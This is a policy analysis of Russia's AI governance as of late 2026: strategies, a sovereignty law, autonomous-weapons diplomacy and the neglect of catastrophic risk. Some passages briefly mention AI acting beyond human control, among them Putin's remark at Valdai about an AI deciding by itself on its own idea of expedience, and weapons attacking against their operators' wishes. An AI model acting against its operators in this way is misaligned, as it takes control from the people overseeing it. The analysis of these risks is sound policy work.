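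Profil reports that Putin also warned about "shadow" AI, the use of AI tools at work without the employer's knowledge. For example, a nurse might paste patient records into a foreign chatbot to save time. This problem is probably far more common than a foreign shutdown. Bans on foreign tools may make it worse if the approved domestic ones are less useful, because staff will then have more reason to hide what they do.

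### Is there already a strategy to 2036?

Reports of the speech differ on Putin's proposal to update the national strategy. Балакирев quotes him as proposing to update the strategy *rasschitannuyu do 2036 goda*, "designed to run to 2036". In Russian, this phrase describes the strategy to be updated, as though one to 2036 already existed. Шилова (2026), in the Izvestia report *Путин выступил на конференции «Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта». Главное*, writes that he proposed to update the strategy "to 2036".

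Russia's 2019 AI strategy, as amended in 2024, is still in force and runs to 2030. No decree appears to have approved a strategy to 2036, so the Izvestia wording, in which 2036 is the end date of a version not yet written, makes more sense. The date may come from Russia's national development goals, which Putin set by decree in May 2024 for the period to 2030 and, in outline, to 2036.

If the strategy's three-year rule for amendments still applies, the next amendments should come by February 2027 in any case. Putin gave only a general idea of their content. According to Балакирев, Putin wanted people and autonomous systems to work together as harmoniously as possible, and said this would require changes to management, production, the economy and social services. The amendments could include a chapter on when humans must stay in charge, or only advice on reorganising factories.

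He also proposed that Russia approve a national action plan for AI. It's unclear how this would relate to the national plan for introducing generative AI that he had already ordered the government and the regions to write. Named officials are responsible for the earlier plan and have to report on it, but the new one was still a proposal when he finished speaking.

### What the proposals would need to take effect

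| Proposal of November 2026 | What exists already | What would make it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy to 2036 | Strategy to 2030, in force | A presidential decree |
| List of actions that need a human | Voluntary clause 3.1 of the ethics code; central bank recommendations | A federal law, or contracts between platforms and their users |
| Liability insurance for agents | Compulsory in legal test regimes; optional for sovereign and national models | A federal law |
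| Domestic models in critical infrastructure | Government power to reserve fields, from March 2027 | A government act under the July law |

The proposal on infrastructure needs the fewest further steps, because parliament has already given the government the necessary power. The list of reserved actions needs the most, since industry bodies first have to agree on it, then the government has to accept it, and a general duty for all companies would require another law. Platforms could act sooner by writing limits into their terms of service, but these would bind only their own customers.

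Putin usually turns some of what he says at the conference into instructions with deadlines. He issued those from the 2025 conference on 3 January 2026. No instructions from the November 2026 speech appear to have been published by 5 December. If he follows last year's timetable, officials will learn around the new year which of the proposals they have to carry out.

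## How the documents rank development, sovereignty and safety

Economic growth has the firmest support of all the aims in Russia's AI documents. It has a numerical target for 2030, officials who must work towards it and a government that can spend money on it. Support for sovereignty has been nearly as firm since the July 2026 law. People have solid protection mainly inside the legal test regimes, and only a voluntary code clearly mentions a threat from strong AI itself.

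### Four tests for each aim

The table compares the documents by showing whether each one names an aim, places a duty on anyone to pursue it, sets a number with a deadline (a "target"), and gives some body the power to act. We use several tests because a document can include an aim without any measures to advance it. A question mark means the answer is doubtful, and a dash means the document has no clear provision on the aim.

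| Aim | 2019 strategy | 2020 concept and test regimes | 2021 ethics code | 2024 revision | July 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | named, duty, power | named, duty?, target?, power | named, duty?, power? | named, duty, target, power | named, power |
| Sovereignty | named, duty | – | – | named, duty | named, duty?, target?, power |
| Protection of individuals | named, duty? | named, duty, power | named, duty?, power? | named, duty?, target? | named, duty? |
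| State security | named, duty? | named | – | named, duty? | named, duty?, power |
| Loss of control | named? | named? | named, duty?, power? | named? | – |

Putin's November 2026 speech is not in the table because it binds nobody. Most of the aims would get "named" and nothing more.

The ethics code's duties and powers are doubtful because companies choose whether to sign it, and its commission can do little except propose expulsion. The strategy's duties to protect people and the state are also doubtful, because its principles bind only those who carry out the strategy. The 2024 revision requires developers to meet information security standards where AI could damage national security, but this requirement depends on a list of fields.

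Under the 2026 law, most duties fall on developers who voluntarily seek one of the two new statuses. However, from March 2027 the government can make sovereignty compulsory in a field by reserving that field for domestic models. The law doesn't seem to give anyone a similar power to order safety tests.

The doubtful targets have numbers or dates that don't quite measure the aim. The revision's only such target is for public trust in AI. Some tram programmes set minimum distances, but each distance applies to a single experiment. The 2026 law sets a threshold of 50% Russian control and gives existing systems until September 2032 to meet it, but it doesn't commit the state to any particular level of independence.

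The bottom row depends most on how generously the texts are read. The strategy, the 2020 concept and the revision all have wording on harm that is broad enough that it could cover a system people can't stop, but none of them describes such a system. On a strict reading, all three entries would be dashes.

The tests somewhat favour growth, because officials can count roubles and graduates more easily than prevented disasters. This might excuse the lack of a target for loss of control, but not the lack of duties, since a rule that operators must be able to switch a system off doesn't depend on statistics.

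### Military AI, which the civil documents leave out

The 2019 strategy doesn't mention military uses, and the ethics code covers only civil systems. Yet one of the more obvious ways that losing control of AI could kill people is a weapon attacking against its operators' wishes. Russia has explained its position on autonomous weapons mostly at the United Nations, in a group of government experts in Geneva. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

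Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, summarizes Russia's position on autonomous weapons in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). Russia holds that humans must remain responsible for lethal force, but that each state may decide how humans exercise control. It therefore rejects a common standard such as "meaningful human control" and argues that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

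Russia lists concrete ways to keep control of a weapon. They include limits on the kinds of target and on the area, time and scale of an attack, as well as realistic testing, certified operators, and a technical means of intervening or switching the weapon off. The ethics code has nothing as specific for civil AI. But Russia presents the weapons measures as options for states to choose from, and a commander could meet the standard by planning the mission and keeping the ability to abort it, without approving each strike.

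Mako adds that a 2022 concept for the Russian armed forces sets internal guidelines on human accountability. He also says the national strategy covers military uses, but the 2019 text does not mention them, so the armed forces' concept is better evidence.

Leaving the details to states has some merit. An air-defence gun with two seconds to hit a missile needs different supervision from a drone that searches a town for hours, and a single threshold may not suit both. But a state that sets its own standard also judges its own compliance. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that supporters of new rules also see a gap in existing law, because it places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines.

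Mako's main objection is based on Russia's conduct in Ukraine. Russia argues that well-designed autonomous weapons can spare civilians because they are precise and never tire. In 2025, however, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288, 120% more casualties than the year before. Operators steer some Russian drones through a fibre-optic cable so that jamming can't cut off their control, and Russian forces have used these drones to hunt civilians.

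This is good evidence against the claim that the technology has made the war more humane. It is less relevant to loss of control, because people made the final decisions, but human control protects civilians only if the people exercising it want to spare them.

Russia voted against General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) said the resolutions were meant to undermine the Geneva group. In a 2025 statement to the UN, the Russian Federation again called that group the best forum, because it is supposed to balance humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. The forum also suits a state that wants no new treaty, because countries take decisions under the convention by consensus and a single objection can block one.

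By September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign for a treaty. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was then weakened through the last night of talks. The "protocol" became an "instrument". At about two in the morning Russia still objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed.

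The countries finally agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for legal rules, and he relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. But the outcome is not in dispute. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that the talks will run to 2028 without a commitment to binding rules, and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also names Russia as the country that blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States.

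### Russia and international AI agreements

Outside the military field, Russia has endorsed some international texts on AI but not others. It approved UNESCO's voluntary Recommendation in 2021. In November 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. Russia was not among them, but Britain, the host, had not invited it.

On 18 November 2026 the Russian government accepted the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to RT. China proposed the organization in 2025. It is too early to know whether the organization will set safety rules, so Russia's membership is better evidence of its ties with China than of its views on risk.

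On 1 October 2026, Putin told the Valdai Club, a Russian forum on international affairs, that the world needed to work out common rules for AI use in good time, RT reported. Seven weeks later, Russian diplomats refused to negotiate any rules for autonomous weapons.

Russia probably came closest to an agreement on catastrophic risk in talks with China and the United States about nuclear weapons. Shortly before the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their negotiators were discussing limits on AI in nuclear command, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. A commitment to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would have addressed both loss of control and state security.

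The leaders' joint declaration was much vaguer. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, sums up what they agreed as UN reform, more refined fuel, less interference by international courts and opposition to nuclear war, and does not list AI. RT reported that Putin said afterwards that the three had broadly agreed to pay attention to certain uses of AI to prevent security threats. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), he also said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

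According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, the American treasury secretary described a firmer understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, but he attributed it only to Trump and Xi. As of early December 2026, Russia does not appear to have accepted any binding international limit on AI.

### How far Russian models are from the frontier

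On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Putin said that Russia had a global advantage in AI, according to RT. Moscow 24 reported that he also said Russia had the electricity AI needs and world-class reserves of oil, gas and coal. Energy is an advantage because data centres use a great deal of it, but a country with plenty of power may still lack the chips needed to build a leading model.

However, almost all major Russian models build on foreign ones, according to bne IntelliNews. A developer who adapts an open foreign model can make it better at Russian or at banking, but will rarely make it more capable overall than the best proprietary foreign models. So it is fair to place Russia behind the frontier, though we can't tell from this by how many months.

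According to CSET, a Russian think tank concluded in its index for 2020 that the country's AI industry was already lagging, and recommended three to five times as much money for research.

### Has Russia neglected catastrophic risk?

The bottom row of the table is the best evidence that Russian policy has neglected catastrophic risk. The strategy has made strong AI a goal since 2019 without requiring research into controlling it, and the July 2026 law doesn't appear to require developers to test models for dangerous abilities. Kuteynikov and Popovets come closest to making this criticism in their assessment of the law, but they write about risk in general and don't specifically criticise the neglect of catastrophic risk.

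The main objection is that Putin, who approves the strategy, is evidently aware that AI could act without human control. At Valdai he said there was already a case of AI making a decision by itself, based on its own understanding of what was expedient, and that this concerned both civil and military uses. He expected algorithms to take on more and more responsibility, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. He also called the limits on AI in war a question of humanity's survival, according to Life.ru.

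In the same speech he warned of a different danger, "digital totalitarianism", in which certain people tune algorithms to their own interests and make everyone alike. This is a fear of misuse, though misuse on that scale would also be a catastrophe.

So Russia's leadership does consider catastrophic risk, but neglects it in the rules. In the five years since the ethics code, officials have not turned its clause on strong AI into a duty for anyone. The speech of November 2026 may lead to limits on agents, but its examples were contracts and payments, not threats to humanity's survival.

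### Safety as protection from foreign control

Putin is the clearest supporter of this view of safety. His image of someone abroad pressing a button is about foreign control, and so is his demand that Russia itself set the requirements for its models. At Valdai he asked how states that increasingly rely on digital technology could ensure their sovereignty. He almost equated sovereignty with security, explaining that he meant guaranteeing the states' security and distinct identity without cutting them off from world progress or letting them fall behind.

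Zharova puts the idea in legal terms by treating AI as a matter of information security and national security throughout its life cycle. The idea also fits the July law, whose main safeguard for sensitive systems is the use of a Russian model, and Russia's insistence in Geneva that human control of weapons is a matter for each state to decide.

Much of Russia's AI regulation has nothing to do with foreign technology. The registration of medical software, the use of test drivers in driverless trams and the central bank's advice on payments would make just as much sense if every chip and model in the country were Russian.

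The difference seems to depend on who makes the rules. Regulators of particular industries focus on patients, passengers and bank customers, while the president and the law on large models focus more on dependence. This matters for loss of control because that risk is most likely to arise from large models, where the president's view of safety prevails.

### Putting development first when a country is behind

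In 2019, the economy ministry and the strategy made the economic argument, warning of lost markets and excessive regulation. There is also a decent safety argument, though Russian officials rarely make it. If the most dangerous systems appear first in American or Chinese laboratories, strict rules for Sber would do little to prevent a global disaster and would slow Russia's growth.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Russian laboratories account for 2% of the risk that someone builds an uncontrollable AI system, and that strict rules would halve their contribution. The world's risk would then fall by 1%. A government behind the frontier might therefore prefer to put its effort elsewhere.

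The calculation leaves out the harm AI does where people use it. A hospital in Kazan that lets an AI agent make purchases has to deal with the agent's mistakes whether the model came from Moscow or abroad. Ordinary software can also cause the discrimination that worries the legal scholar Deineko.

The argument also fits badly with Russia's own ambitions. The strategy calls for state support so that Russia leads in the methods that could produce strong AI, and Putin now claims a global advantage. A government can't reasonably plan to reach the frontier while excusing its lack of rules by saying it won't get there. If the plan works, Russia will need the rules in place beforehand.

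Being behind in AI has one safety benefit for Russia. Foreign laboratories and institutes have already developed tests for dangerous abilities, and Russia could adopt them, as it adopted an international standard for its terminology. This would cost far less than developing its own tests, which weakens the claim that a poorer competitor can't afford to be careful.

### Declarations that may prove little

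CSET criticized the 2019 strategy for vague metrics and missing enforcement, which suggests that it was mostly a statement of intentions. Two facts partly support this reading: Russia missed its microprocessor goal, and the ethics commission has apparently expelled no one. If the reading is right, the order of aims in such a document may reflect little more than what the drafters thought the president wanted to read.

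On this view, the lack of a rule on loss of control proves no more than a grand passage about it would have. But if declarations are so easy to make, the drafters could have included one. The 2024 revision covers sanctions, trust, ethics and the definition of a dataset. Omitting loss of control suggests that the drafters weren't thinking about it or didn't want to create expectations.

The state has also backed some of the declarations with money and law. The federal project paid for research centres, for example, and the July law gives favoured developers access to state data. What the state has funded or enforced shows its priorities better than the wording of any principle, and most of it supports development and sovereignty. The main exceptions are the insurance duty and the commissions that investigate accidents, both of which apply only in test regimes.

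For this reason, the table's entries for duties and powers deserve more weight than those for names. They may change in 2027, when the government can begin to reserve fields for domestic models and industry may agree on a list of actions that AI agents must not take alone. If the state enforces the reserved fields but leaves the limits on agents to the companies, it will be harder to argue that its priorities have no practical effect.
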